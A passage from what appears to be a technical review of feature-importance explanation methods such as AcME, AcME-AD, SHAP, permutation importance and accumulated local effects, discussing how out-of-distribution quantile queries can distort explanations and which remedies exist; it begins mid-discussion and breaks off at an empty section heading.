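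The second draw shows how often the top feature changes by chance, which was 8.0% of the time. Shuffling all six features raised that rate to 20.4%, although hardly any more copies were flagged. Breaking up real combinations of feature values can therefore change an explanation without taking the model far from its data, at least by this measure. Shuffling also barely changed how well the linear models matched the forest on real rows near each case. Two linear models can fit about equally well and still have different coefficients.

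LIME's own sampling had a much larger effect, but it differs from the reference in several ways. It draws from the whole table instead of the neighbourhood, changes how far the copies spread, and ignores the dependence between features. Burger says the comparison doesn't isolate one cause, so the 90% figure can't be attributed to extrapolation.

Local AcME also takes values from the whole table, but it changes one feature at a time, while LIME can change all six. AcME's queries would therefore often be closer to the data than LIME's copies. The 35.9% figure is a reason to take the same measurement for AcME, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate of AcME's result.

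Another of Burger's experiments shows how much the strength of a correlation matters in real data. He took pairs of measurements from breast cancer samples and added random noise, either to each measurement independently or in a way that followed their correlation. For mean radius and mean perimeter, which have a correlation of about 0.998, 66% of the altered points were in sparse regions with independent noise and 12% with correlated noise. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of about 0.31, the figures were 7.5% and 7.3%. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that weak correlations rarely make a quantile query unusual.

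Burger also found that adding noise to five numerical features of the Adult data produced an impossible value, such as a negative capital gain, in 73% of rows, even when the noise followed the correlations between features. AcME avoids such values because quantiles stay within the observed range, but its queries can still pair a large capital gain with a person who would never have one.

### How AcME-AD scores an alarm

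Anomaly detectors are meant to handle rows unlike their training data, so the argument against out-of-distribution queries needs rethinking for them.

AcME-AD, which Zaccaria and colleagues designed for such detectors, ranks features by the four-part score outlined earlier. It first rescales the anomaly score to run from 0 to 1, with the alarm threshold at 0.5. Let $f(\mathbf{x})$ be the rescaled score of the row being explained, and let $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest scores among the quantile queries for feature $j$. The first two sub-scores are

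$$D_j = f_{\max} - f_{\min} \qquad\qquad R_j = \frac{f(\mathbf{x}) - f_{\min}}{D_j}$$

$R_j$ is close to 1 if the row's own value for the feature is about as suspicious as any value tried. The third, $C_j$, is 1 if the queries fall on both sides of the threshold and 0 otherwise. If $C_j$ is 1, the fourth, $Q_j$, is 1 minus the smallest shift in quantile level that changes the verdict. If $C_j$ is 0, so is $Q_j$. With the default weights, the importance of the feature is

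$$I_j = 0.3D_j + 0.2R_j + 0.3C_j + 0.2Q_j$$

Users can change the weights. AcME-AD ranks features for the detector as a whole by adding up their scores over all rows the detector flags.

### Tests with known or suspected causes

Zaccaria and colleagues first tested AcME-AD on simulated data with six features. The first two were each row's coordinates on a plane, and the other four were random noise. Normal rows were within 3 units of the centre, while anomalies formed a ring from 4 to 30 units away. They trained a detector on 1,000 rows, 100 of them anomalies, and then explained new anomalies located along the horizontal axis, the vertical axis and the diagonal between them.

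AcME-AD usually ranked the right feature first, and for anomalies on the diagonal it ranked the two map features highest. KernelSHAP did about as well. The diagonal is the hardest case for a method that changes one feature at a time, because if an anomaly is 15 units out on both axes, resetting one coordinate to zero still leaves it 15 units from the centre.

However, the two map features were uncorrelated, and the noise features were independent. As in AcME's own simulations, there was no strong correlation for a query to break, so the test provides little evidence about whether explanations are faithful when they query a model outside its training data.

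The second test used 213 pieces of glass, described by their refractive index and the concentrations of eight elements. Window glass counted as normal. Earlier work suggested that aluminium and barium distinguish headlamp glass from window glass, so Zaccaria and colleagues expected both to rank highly for headlamps. The detector flagged 28 of the 29 headlamp pieces. AcME-AD ranked barium or aluminium first for most of them, as did KernelSHAP and a method specific to this type of detector.

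The sub-scores make this result harder to interpret. The range $D_j$ was mostly between 0.01 and 0.04, so it usually added at most about 0.012 to a feature's importance, while $R_j$ could add up to 0.2. Changing aluminium altered the detector's classification of three pieces, barium and potassium two each, and magnesium one. For at least 20 of the 28 pieces, no single change made the detector classify the glass as normal, and $R_j$ largely determined the ranking. Yet Zaccaria and colleagues found no consistent ranking in $R_j$ alone, so it's a little surprising that the combined score agreed so well with expectations.

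They also trained detectors on only the features AcME-AD ranked highest, and these usually did better than detectors trained on random features. On the glass data, the best set was magnesium, calcium, sodium and refractive index, without aluminium or barium. They explain that this ranking covered all the unusual types of glass, not just headlamps. Like the Boston check, this test shows whether a group of features is useful, not whether each score is faithful.

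The features in Glass also depend on each other in ways that a correlation table can understate. The concentrations are shares of the same material, so a piece with more barium must have less of something else. The refractive index depends on the composition, so nobody could change it without changing the composition too. But when Dandolo and colleagues used AcME to explain a classifier trained on these data, they reported that lowering only the refractive index of one piece, from its 0.59 quantile to its 0.33 quantile, would cut the probability of one glass type from 0.21 to 0.04.

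### Fair test or artefact?

Suppose pressure and temperature in a machine normally rise together, and a query lowers the pressure but leaves the temperature high. A good detector should give this combination a high anomaly score. If the aim is to describe how the detector responds, the query is a fair test, and a more realistic query would not show that response.

An engineer, however, usually wants to know why this particular alarm went off. If vibration caused it, the query adds a second fault that the machine never had. The anomaly score then rises because the combination of values is new, regardless of whether pressure contributed to the original alarm, so the rise is an artefact when used to explain that alarm.

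AcME-AD's default score gives some protection against this. In the made-up example below, the original row has an anomaly score of 0.60, and pressure did not contribute to the alarm. Lowering the vibration turns the alarm off, and the nearest query that does so is 0.2 quantile levels away.

| Feature | Lowest score | Highest score | $D_j$ | $R_j$ | $C_j$ | $Q_j$ | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
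| Vibration | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.705 |
| Pressure, if the detector ignores the broken link | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.203 |
| Pressure, if the detector reacts to the broken link | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.054 |

The new fault makes pressure look less important because the original row now seems less anomalous compared with the queries. The fault also can't add to pressure's importance by changing the detector's verdict, since the detector had already flagged the row. Plain AcME would make pressure look more important, because any large change in the prediction raises its score.

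This protection does not apply to a row that the detector classifies as normal. For such a row, a single impossible combination of values can push the score over the threshold and give the feature up to half of the total weight. Even for an alarm, the what-if plot shows the high scores, which a user may read as a warning about low pressure.

The case is clearer when a broken dependence between features caused the alarm. A detector might flag the man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 55 kg because of that combination. Queries at higher weights then restore the usual relationship and lower the anomaly score, so AcME-AD would correctly attribute the anomaly to weight. It could also attribute it to height, since queries at lower heights lower the score too.

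### What isolation forests do with new combinations

Whether a detector reacts to a broken dependence depends on how the detector works. Most of the AcME-AD tests used an isolation forest, a collection of random trees. Each tree takes a sample of the training rows and splits it repeatedly, each time choosing a random feature and a random value within the range of the rows being split. A row that takes few splits to separate from the others gets a high anomaly score.

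All the splits fall between values in the sample, so raising a feature beyond its largest sampled value doesn't change the anomaly score. Quantile queries mostly avoid this problem because they stay within each feature's range, but some still fall in gaps between groups of rows.

The factory machine in the earlier example runs either cold and slow or hot and fast, but a query might make it cold and fast. A tree that splits on temperature first sends the query to the cold group, where later splits group it with the fastest of the cold, slow rows. A tree that splits on speed first groups it with the coldest of the hot, fast rows. Either way, the query ends up with rows at the edge of a real group, however far it is from that group. The forest may therefore give an impossible combination about the same score as an ordinary row near the edge.

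The artefact can thus also work in the opposite direction from the pressure example. Suppose the forest flags a fast machine because it is far too hot, and a query lowers the temperature to an ordinary cold value. The score may drop below the threshold even though no machine has ever run cold and fast. AcME-AD would then treat temperature as more important because changing it changed the verdict, and its plot would suggest a fix that nobody has seen work. This possibility follows from how the trees split, but the AcME-AD studies don't measure how often it happens.

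*Interpretable Data-driven Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes with ExIFFI* (Frizzo, Borsatti and colleagues, 2024) refers to "structural biases inherent in" isolation forests and uses an extended version whose splits can slant across several features at once. Slanted splits are better suited to detecting points that break the correlation between features, so the two kinds of forest could give quite different scores to the same quantile query.

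### Alarms in industrial data

In *Enabling Efficient and Flexible Interpretability of Data-driven Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes*, Zaccaria, Masiero and colleagues (2024) applied AcME-AD to the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements. They combined 70 normal runs with three in which the cooling water temperature varied at random. Earlier research had identified the temperature of the plant's separator as the measurement responsible.

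For an isolation forest, AcME-AD ranked the separator temperature first or second in a considerable share of the alarms. Only reactor pressure ranked higher overall. Zaccaria, Masiero and colleagues point out that reactor pressure affects the separator temperature through only one other variable, so the forest may have used this link. That is plausible, but the link also means that a query that changes only one of the two measurements may break the relationship between them.

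In their plot for one alarm, the separator temperature starts very high. Lowering it makes the forest classify the row as normal, but lowering it further makes the row abnormal again. Such low temperatures may be abnormal in themselves, or only in combination with the other 51 measurements, which still describe a plant with a hot separator. An analyst could check by finding real rows with the same low temperature. If the forest classifies those rows as normal, the combination is the better explanation.

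Frizzo and colleagues, whose group overlaps with AcME's designers, compared four explanation methods on the same simulated plant. They removed features from the detector in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and measured how its performance changed. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the two curves. Their own method, ExIFFI, scored 11.9, compared with 9.3 for AcME-AD, 6.8 for DIFFI and 6.0 for KernelSHAP. The comparison wasn't quite even, since DIFFI explained a different detector and KernelSHAP used only 2% of the data as background. The results suggest that AcME-AD can pick out useful features, but they don't test its individual what-if predictions.

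In their second application, Zaccaria and colleagues explained alarms from a packaging machine, using 162 features that summarize an hour of operation. The data had no labels, so they worked with experts to choose the detector whose most important features, according to AcME-AD, best matched what the experts knew about the machine. Because they chose the detector for this match, the match isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful, though this may be a reasonable way to select one.

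For one alarm, the most important feature was the total number of warnings during the hour. AcME-AD's queries lowered this total without changing the counts of individual warnings. The plot also suggested that the hour would look normal with more warnings of one type, which tend to accompany high production. If the total includes that type, as its description implies, a query that raises the count without raising the total describes an impossible hour. The detector still scores it, and the plot doesn't distinguish that score from the others.

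## Remedies that change which inputs are queried

If a score depends on queries in regions without training data, one remedy is to query the model elsewhere. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this without retraining it. Most of them also change what the score measures, so a lower score afterwards doesn't prove that the old one came from extrapolation.

### Trimming the quantile range

AcME users can keep only the quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, as Dandolo and colleagues suggest. Partial dependence plots in scikit-learn have long covered only the range from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile by default. Trimming requires no extra computation, and it removes typing errors and isolated extreme cases.

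Narrowing the range of quantiles also slightly reduces the problem of broken correlations in global explanations. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, ten of AcME's 50 queries per feature fall outside the ellipse that contains 99% of the data. If the 50 levels run from 0.1 to 0.9 instead, all the queries fall inside, though the outermost ones only just do. With a correlation of 0.95, the query at the 0.9 quantile falls outside the ellipse again, and only about one case in 4,500 lies farther out.

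Trimming can fail to help local explanations. In the earlier case with both features at their 0.95 quantiles, 33 of the 50 queries for one feature fell outside the ellipse. With levels from 0.1 to 0.9, the number is 34. Trimming concentrates the queries on low and middle values, which don't fit a case whose other feature is high. Because the correlation involves both features, limiting one feature alone can't prevent queries from breaking it.

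Trimming can also hide a feature's real effect. If more than nine people in ten have no capital gains, every quantile up to the 0.9 level is zero, so trimming the levels above 0.9 gives capital gains a score of zero no matter how strongly the model responds to large gains.

### Values that fit the rest of the row

Conditional replacement takes a feature's new values from its distribution given the other features. In the earlier example, men of 190 cm weighed about 87 kg on average, with a standard deviation of about 14 kg. If their weights are roughly normal, the 0.1 and 0.9 conditional quantiles are about 70 and 105 kg. These replace the marginal quantiles of 55 and 96 kg, so the explanation no longer queries the model about a man of 190 cm and 55 kg.

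On a normal scale, the query at level $q$ becomes

$$z_q = m + \sqrt{1 - R_j^2}\;\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

where $m$ is the value that the other features predict, $R_j^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that they predict, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the $q$ quantile of a standard normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.9, the ranges look like this, in standard deviations from the feature's mean:

| Distribution used | 0.05 quantile | Median | 0.95 quantile |
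|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −1.64 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Conditional, other feature at its mean | −0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Conditional, other feature at its 0.95 quantile | 0.76 | 1.48 | 2.20 |

The conditional ranges are 44% as wide as the marginal range. For the case in the last row, the conditional range runs from about the 0.78 to the 0.99 marginal quantile. At the 0.05 quantile, the marginal query is 7.2 conditional standard deviations from its expected value, while the conditional query is 1.6 away.

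With real data, somebody has to estimate the conditional distribution first. Borgonovo and colleagues do it for permutation importance with the following algorithm:

1. Map every feature to a normal scale by its quantiles, so that a value at the 0.9 quantile becomes 1.28.
2. On that scale, predict the feature of interest from all the others with a flexible regression.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual value, which leaves a residual for each row.
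4. Shuffle the residuals across the rows, and add each one to the prediction for its new row.
5. Map the results back to the feature's original scale.

Shuffling residuals is an older idea, but doing it on the normal scale is new. Borgonovo and colleagues shuffled residuals without this scale for two uniform features with a correlation of 0.95, and some new points landed outside the square that contained the data. On the normal scale, the algorithm only changes which quantile a row receives, so every value stays within the feature's observed range.

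They also prove that if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another, the new rows have the same joint distribution as the original ones. This holds because residuals in jointly normal data have the same spread whatever the other features are, so a residual from one row is equally plausible on any other. Without a Gaussian copula, this can fail. For example, if weight varied far more among tall people than among short ones, even on the normal scale, a large residual from a tall man could be assigned to a short woman, for whom it would be implausible.

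Borgonovo and colleagues' other algorithm uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve the dependence among them and are created without looking at the outcome. The algorithm generates the knockoffs on the normal scale and maps them back to the original scale. The knockoffs are valid if the same copula assumption holds.

### What happened to the scores

In the ten-feature test with a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores far above the conditional benchmark. Both algorithms brought the scores of the linear regression and the neural network close to the benchmark. The random forest's scores also moved closer, but less reliably.

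The effect was larger on the Boston Housing data, where Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with an interaction term for every pair of features. The model explained about 92% of the variance in prices on held-out data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large residential lots raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so predictions on the shuffled data were far worse than always guessing the average price. Shuffling residuals instead raised the error by 0.72. For the crime rate, the increase fell from about 95 to 0.65.

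Such a large fall is strong evidence of extrapolation. Conditional replacement lowers a correlated feature's score even in an additive linear model, where extrapolation does no harm, but only in proportion to the variance that the other features predict. They predict a little more than half of the variance in zoning, which would cut its score roughly in half, but the score fell to a three-hundredth. Products of features are a likely cause, since they can become huge when a row combines values that never occur together. SHAP had the same problem with this regression. For a neighbourhood with a price of $8,800 and a prediction of $6,000, it gave the property-tax rate an attribution of $448,000, and one of the predictions used to compute that attribution was about −$1 million.

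The other two models were less affected. Restricting the shuffles changed the random forest's scores little. For the neural network, highway access scored about four times as high with ordinary shuffling as with shuffled residuals, which Borgonovo and colleagues interpret as inflation. But this gap could arise without any extrapolation, because the other features predict about 87% of the variance in highway access. With that much predicted, shuffling only the residuals would reduce the score of an additive linear model more than sevenfold.

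### Software for conditional sampling

AcME has no conditional option, but general tools for drawing conditional values now exist. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, present a package for the statistics language R that calculates many kinds of feature importance and lets users choose how to draw the replacements. Its manual, mlr-org's *Feature Importance Methods for Global Explanations* (2026), lists these samplers for version 1.1.0:

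| Sampler | Source of the new values | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | a formula that assumes jointly normal features | numerical features only; values can leave the observed range |
| Adversarial random forest (the default) | a forest that models the joint distribution | needs more time and memory |
| Conditional inference tree (experimental) | training rows in the same leaf of a tree | slower than neighbours; small leaves produce duplicates |
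| Nearest neighbours | the most similar training rows | sensitive to the number of neighbours; may do poorly in new regions |
| Knockoffs | artificial copies of the features | works with only one of the package's importance measures |

An adapted version of AcME could draw a few hundred values for the case being explained and use their quantiles. The nearest-neighbour sampler would suit this well, because the weights queried for the tall man would come from real people who resemble him on the other features.

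Burk and colleagues demonstrate the package on 5,000 simulated rows with the formula $y = 2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ have no effect. These are the importance scores for random forests:

| Feature | True coefficient | Ordinary shuffling | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 6.67 | 3.06 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.152 | 0.004 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 1.82 | 1.87 |
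| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

Knockoffs removed almost all the importance of $x_2$, and its score was no longer significantly different from zero. They also removed more than half of the importance of $x_1$, even though the formula uses $x_1$ as much as before.

### The price of conditioning

That loss is the main objection to conditional methods. Hooker and Mentch had preferred them to ordinary permutation, but Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider underestimating a feature as serious as extrapolating. For a linear model whose features have a variance of 1, they show that the conditional permutation score of a feature with coefficient $\beta_1$ and one correlated partner is

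$$2\beta_1^2(1 - \rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. At 0.9 the feature keeps 19% of the score it would have if it were independent. It needs a coefficient 2.3 times as large to tie with an independent feature. AcME's score counts changes, not squared changes, so a conditional version would shrink less, to about 44%.

This can change a ranking considerably, as the ten-feature test shows. Under the benchmark Borgonovo and colleagues use, $x_7$ scores 0.0438 with a coefficient of 0.5, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ score 0.0332 with coefficients of 1. A perfect conditional method would therefore rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ above only $x_6$, which has no effect. In a table with height, weight and body mass index, any two columns determine the third, so all three would score zero even if the model used only those columns.

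Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. Borgonovo and colleagues describe their scores as measuring the information that only the scored feature carries. Such scores help someone decide whether to stop collecting one measurement, although dropping both $x_1$ and $x_2$ because each had a low score would be a mistake. They are the wrong measure for someone who wants to know how strongly the model responds to a feature. Zhu and Apley add that a correlation may not last. If operators start to control two settings separately, both will have their full effect.

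Dividing a conditional score by $\sqrt{1 - R_j^2}$ would undo the shrinkage for a linear model. For any other model, this correction assumes that the response continues in a straight line beyond the conditional range. That is still extrapolation, using the analyst's line instead of the model's prediction.

Conditional replacement also depends on a second model, which describes the features. Sarpong and Commey recommend keeping altered inputs near the data, for example with a generative model, but they name the need to check that extra model as the drawback. If a Gaussian copula held and the estimates were accurate, shuffled residuals and knockoffs should give about the same score. On the Boston data, they gave 0.72 and 54 for the zoning feature, so at least one of the algorithms must have produced rows with the wrong distribution. Nearly three quarters of the neighbourhoods have exactly zero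 land zoned for large lots, so this feature doesn't map neatly to a normal scale.

Some extrapolation remains if the second model's values spread too widely, and the feature loses importance it should have kept if they spread too little. The problem gets harder with more features. Zhu and Apley point out that methods that shuffle values only among similar rows need larger groups of rows as the number of correlated features grows, until shuffling within a group also requires substantial extrapolation.

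Anomalies can make conditional queries unreliable. When the man of 190 cm and 55 kg triggers an alarm, conditional queries for his weight are what a reviewer needs, because they show the score at weights that are normal for men of his height. But when several of a machine's readings are abnormal at once, a conditional query for one reading depends on its distribution given the other abnormal readings. The training data contain few or no such rows, so the second model has to extrapolate when it estimates that distribution.

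### Short steps between quantiles

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid modelling the features at all. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed them as a replacement for partial dependence plots. The calculation also uses quantiles, but only as the edges of bins:

1. Cut the feature's range into $K$ bins at its quantiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of rows.
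2. For each row, run the model twice, with the feature at the lower and then the upper edge of the row's own bin. Leave the row's other features alone.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions within each bin.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest bin to the value of interest.

In symbols,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{bin } k} \left[ f(z_k, \mathbf{x}_{-j}^{(i)}) - f(z_{k-1}, \mathbf{x}_{-j}^{(i)}) \right]$$

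where $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the edges of bin $k$, $n_k$ is the number of rows in it, and $k(x)$ is the bin that contains $x$. A final step shifts the curve so that it averages zero.

With 50 bins, the one just above the median of a normal feature is only 0.05 standard deviations wide. At a correlation of 0.9, a row in that bin moves by at most about a tenth of a conditional standard deviation. The end bins are much wider. In a sample of 500, the top one runs from about 2 to 3 standard deviations above the mean, so a row there can move by more than two conditional standard deviations.

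The scores don't shrink, because the steps add up over the feature's whole range. In a linear model with slope $\beta$, each bin contributes $\beta$ times its width, however strong the correlation. The other features also cancel out. If $f = x_1 + x_2^2$, both predictions for a row contain the same $x_2^2$, so their difference contains only the effect of $x_1$.

Apley tested this formula on 200 points scattered closely around a diagonal line, so the two features had a correlation of about 0.97. For a regression tree with 100 leaves, the ALE curves were close to the true effects, while partial dependence was badly wrong where the tree had no data. He then added noise to the outcome and fitted a neural network to each of 50 simulated data sets. The networks were about as accurate as the noise allowed. Their ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of their partial dependence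 curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with boosted trees in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*. They simulated two normal features with a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome that depended on both and on their product. They then compared the partial dependence and ALE curves for a tuned XGBoost model with the corresponding curves for the true formula. With 1,250 rows, the mean squared error for $x_1$ was 0.28 for partial dependence and 0.016 for ALE. They don't separate extrapolation from other flaws in the model, but partial dependence averages the model's errors over feature combinations with little or no data, so extrapolation would produce a gap in this direction.

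### Importance scores from ALE curves

The variance of an ALE curve over the data can serve as an importance score. Zhu and Apley use this score for a feature's own effect, and add a more elaborate version that includes its interactions. They fitted 100 neural networks, each to 200 rows generated from the formula $x_1 + x_2^2$ with the same closely related features and noise. The two features should score almost equally, at about 0.29 and 0.30. For permutation importance, which uses a larger scale, the correct values are about 0.41 and 0.43. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations across the networks in brackets.

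| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Network with the largest gap ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.202, 0.379 |
| Shapley, marginal | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.689, 0.005 |
| Permutation | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201, 0.930 |

Averaged over the hundred networks, all three methods give the features almost equal importance. But an analyst usually has only one network, and for one of the hundred, the Shapley scores made $x_2$ look irrelevant.

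Borgonovo and colleagues built two other indices from ALE, with less success. One averages the squared differences in the model's output between bin edges. In the ten-feature test, its values and ranking were far from the benchmark, partly because the index depends on bin width. For a smooth model, halving the width cuts the index to about a quarter. The other index divides each difference by the width of its bin before squaring. It ranked the correlated pair level with the other three features that have a coefficient of 1, which is correct by the coefficients but far too high by the conditional benchmark.

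Squaring each small step also keeps a forest's random jumps up and down from cancelling out. Zhu and Apley avoid this problem for a feature's own effect by adding up the steps first, but one of their interaction scores can still be artificially high with forests and boosted trees.

The simplest change to global AcME would keep its formula and quantile levels but read the changes in prediction from the ALE curve. In a model without interactions, the scores would hardly change. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler score of this kind for its random forests, which is the height of the ALE curve at the 0.9 quantile minus its height at the 0.1 quantile. This score compares two widely separated quantiles without querying the model far from the observed data.

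ALE needs two predictions per row for each feature, regardless of the number of bins. For Boston Housing, that is 13,156 predictions, compared with 650 for AcME and 328,900 for partial dependence at 50 values. In Apley's test on census data from 30,162 people, ALE took about 9 seconds per feature on a laptop, while partial dependence at 100 values took about 9 minutes. The two methods produced nearly identical plots, so using ALE, the safer method, doesn't always change the result.

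### Where ALE falls short

ALE curves are unreliable when their bins hold few rows. Heiß and colleagues show that the sampling error within a bin depends on how many rows it holds and on how much their prediction differences vary, which they do only if the feature interacts with others in the model. When they computed the curves from 250 held-out rows instead of all 1,250, each of roughly 100 bins had two or three rows. ALE's error for $x_1$ tripled to 0.047, while partial dependence's barely rose, to 0.30, so ALE was still much more accurate. They advise computing the curves from the training rows or by cross-validation, because the extra rows matter more than any bias from reusing the training data.

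They also left out the first and last points of every curve, where ALE is least stable. AcME's formula gives extra weight to changes at the ends of a feature's range, so an AcME score based on ALE would need the same precaution.

For AcME's users, the most serious limit of ALE is that it can't answer a what-if question about one case. Its curve adds up steps from different people, mostly short people at the low end of the weight range and mostly tall people at the high end. The sum doesn't predict what would happen to one tall man who lost 30 kg, so ALE can't replace the dots on a local AcME plot.

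Interactions make even the global curve hard to interpret. For $f = x_1 x_2$, with both features on a standard normal scale and correlation $\rho$, Apley shows that the ALE curve of $x_1$ is $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$, which is U-shaped when $\rho$ is positive, while the partial dependence curve is flat at zero. He considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and recommends plotting the two features together.

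### Shifting a whole population

A different approach changes the distribution of a feature across all cases. In *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022) let the user set a new value for a quantile, then look for the distribution with that quantile value that is closest to the original. One of their examples is an economic shock that lowers a country's median wage from \$2,000 to \$1,800.

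Il Idrissi and colleagues measure closeness by Wasserstein distance, which is small if one distribution can turn into the other by moving little probability over short distances. The smallest move that lowers the median would shift only people in the lower half who earn between \$1,800 and \$2,000, and would put them all at exactly \$1,800. Such a pile-up is unrealistic, so they also offer smoother versions based on polynomials that never decrease.

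The method preserves the dependence structure, so people who ranked high on both wage and education still do after the shift, but it can move cases into regions with little data. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, lowering one by half a standard deviation for everyone moves each case by about 1.1 conditional standard deviations. Most cases would stay near the data, but a shift of two standard deviations would move nearly all of them away from it.

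Analysts sometimes deliberately shift an input beyond its observed range. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a model of river levels in which the roughness of the riverbed normally varies between 20 and 50. Because engineers are unsure about the vegetation there, they may want to test the model between 5 and 65. Preserving the dependence between inputs can't supply data for roughness values that nobody has observed.

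These tests also serve a different purpose from AcME. They show how a model's average output or accuracy would change if the population changed, which is useful to a lender who expects applicants' incomes to fall. They don't explain why the model rejected a particular applicant, and a ranking of features would depend on how large a shift the user chose for each.

### Using real cases only

Li and Ting's Distribution-Based Feature Attribution avoids querying the model outside its training data by excluding synthetic inputs. It therefore does not directly show how the model's output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay the same.

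Real cases that differ in weight usually differ in height too, so a plot that stays close to real cases can mix the effects of the two. Apley illustrates this risk with the simplest such plot, which averages the model's predictions over cases with similar values of a feature. For $f = x_1 + x_2^2$ with strongly correlated features, the plot for $x_1$ also includes the effect of $x_2$. In his test with the regression tree, the plots for the two features were almost the same, although the true effect of $x_1$ was a straight line and that of $x_2$ was a curve.

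## Remedies that change the model or flag doubtful queries

Analysts can also keep the quantile queries and change the model, or leave both unchanged and show users which predictions are based on little training data.

### Retraining without a feature

The most direct way to change the model is to fit a new one for each feature. Hooker and Mentch compare three versions:

- **Drop and relearn:** remove the feature's column, fit a new model, and record how much the error rises.
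- **Permute and relearn:** shuffle the column, then fit a new model to the shuffled table. The column is now noise, but the new model has as many inputs as the old one, which makes for a better statistical comparison.
- **Condition and relearn:** redraw the column from its distribution given the other features, then fit a new model.

In each version, the new model makes predictions only for rows like those it learned from, so it doesn't have to extrapolate.

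Hooker and Mentch tried all three on their ten-feature formula, using ten simulated tables of 200 rows. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the three versions ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, for random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. All three lowered the importance of the correlated pair, whereas ordinary permutation had raised it for the forests and networks.

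Retraining a linear regression without a feature measures only the share of the feature's importance that the other features can't replace. Up to a constant factor, $x_1$ scores about 0.017 per row with a coefficient of 1, and $x_7$ scores 0.021 with a coefficient of 0.5. The conditional benchmark of Borgonovo and colleagues also ranks $x_7$ above $x_1$. But removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together gives a score of about 0.32, 18 times the score for removing either one. Hooker and Mentch consider removing pairs and retraining the most reliable check they know for features that can replace each other.

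A retraining score measures how much a feature is worth to someone who can build a new model. It doesn't describe the model already in use. Suppose again that $f = x_1$ and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. A new model trained without $x_1$ can use $x_2$ and predict just as well, so $x_1$ scores zero even though it is the only feature $f$ uses.

Retraining also requires true outcomes, which many anomaly-detection data sets lack, and it can't produce the what-if dots for a single case.

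Hooker and Mentch also mention fitting an additive model, with one curve per feature, to the original model's predictions for real rows. The curves summarize the original model without querying it anywhere else. They would be the same for the earlier models $f$ and $g$, which differ only where there are no data, so this option suits someone who wants faithfulness to learned structure. But it leaves out interactions, and if two features are nearly equal, the data barely determine how to divide an effect between their curves.

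### Training on altered inputs

Hase and colleagues, who object to explanations that depend on a model's random seed, proposed in 2021 to train the model on altered inputs. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of every text to each training batch. The copy has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words.

One remedy is to train the model on altered texts. Researchers tested this on BERT, an early language model, which they trained to judge how one sentence relates to another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Models trained on altered texts did up to 22.9 percentage points better, but lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy on unaltered texts across six data sets.

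The training also changed how well the explanations scored on a common measure, the fall in a model's confidence when one removes the words that an explanation marks as important. On a set of yes-or-no questions, this fall shrank from 73 to 48 points for the best explanation method. Hase and colleagues conclude that it is easier to score well on such measures when the altered inputs are new to the model. That's plausible, but retraining may also have changed how the model uses the words.

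In text, the recipe uses a placeholder to mark a missing word, so the model can learn what to predict without it. A quantile query instead substitutes an ordinary value, such as a weight of 55 kg, and the model can't tell from that value that anything is missing.

Suppose that half of the training rows are real and that the other half have a randomly drawn value in place of feature $j$, with the outcome unchanged. A flexible model with enough data would then learn roughly

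$$f(\mathbf{x}) \approx \frac{p(x_j \mid x_{-j})\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid \mathbf{x}] + p(x_j)\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_{-j}]}{p(x_j \mid x_{-j}) + p(x_j)}$$

Here $p$ is a density, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \mathbf{x}]$ is the average outcome for real rows like this one, and $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_{-j}]$ is the average outcome if one ignores feature $j$. For the man of 190 cm and 55 kg, $p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$ is close to zero, so the model learns to predict the average blood pressure of people of his height and age, whatever they weigh.

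The query is now in-distribution, but the prediction comes from labels that belonged to heavier people. The altered rows also weaken the effect of weight on predictions for ordinary people. This comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, since Hase and colleagues worked only with text. It suggests that the main effect of training on quantile queries would be to make the model insensitive to whichever feature AcME is varying.

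### Calibrating the model for altered inputs

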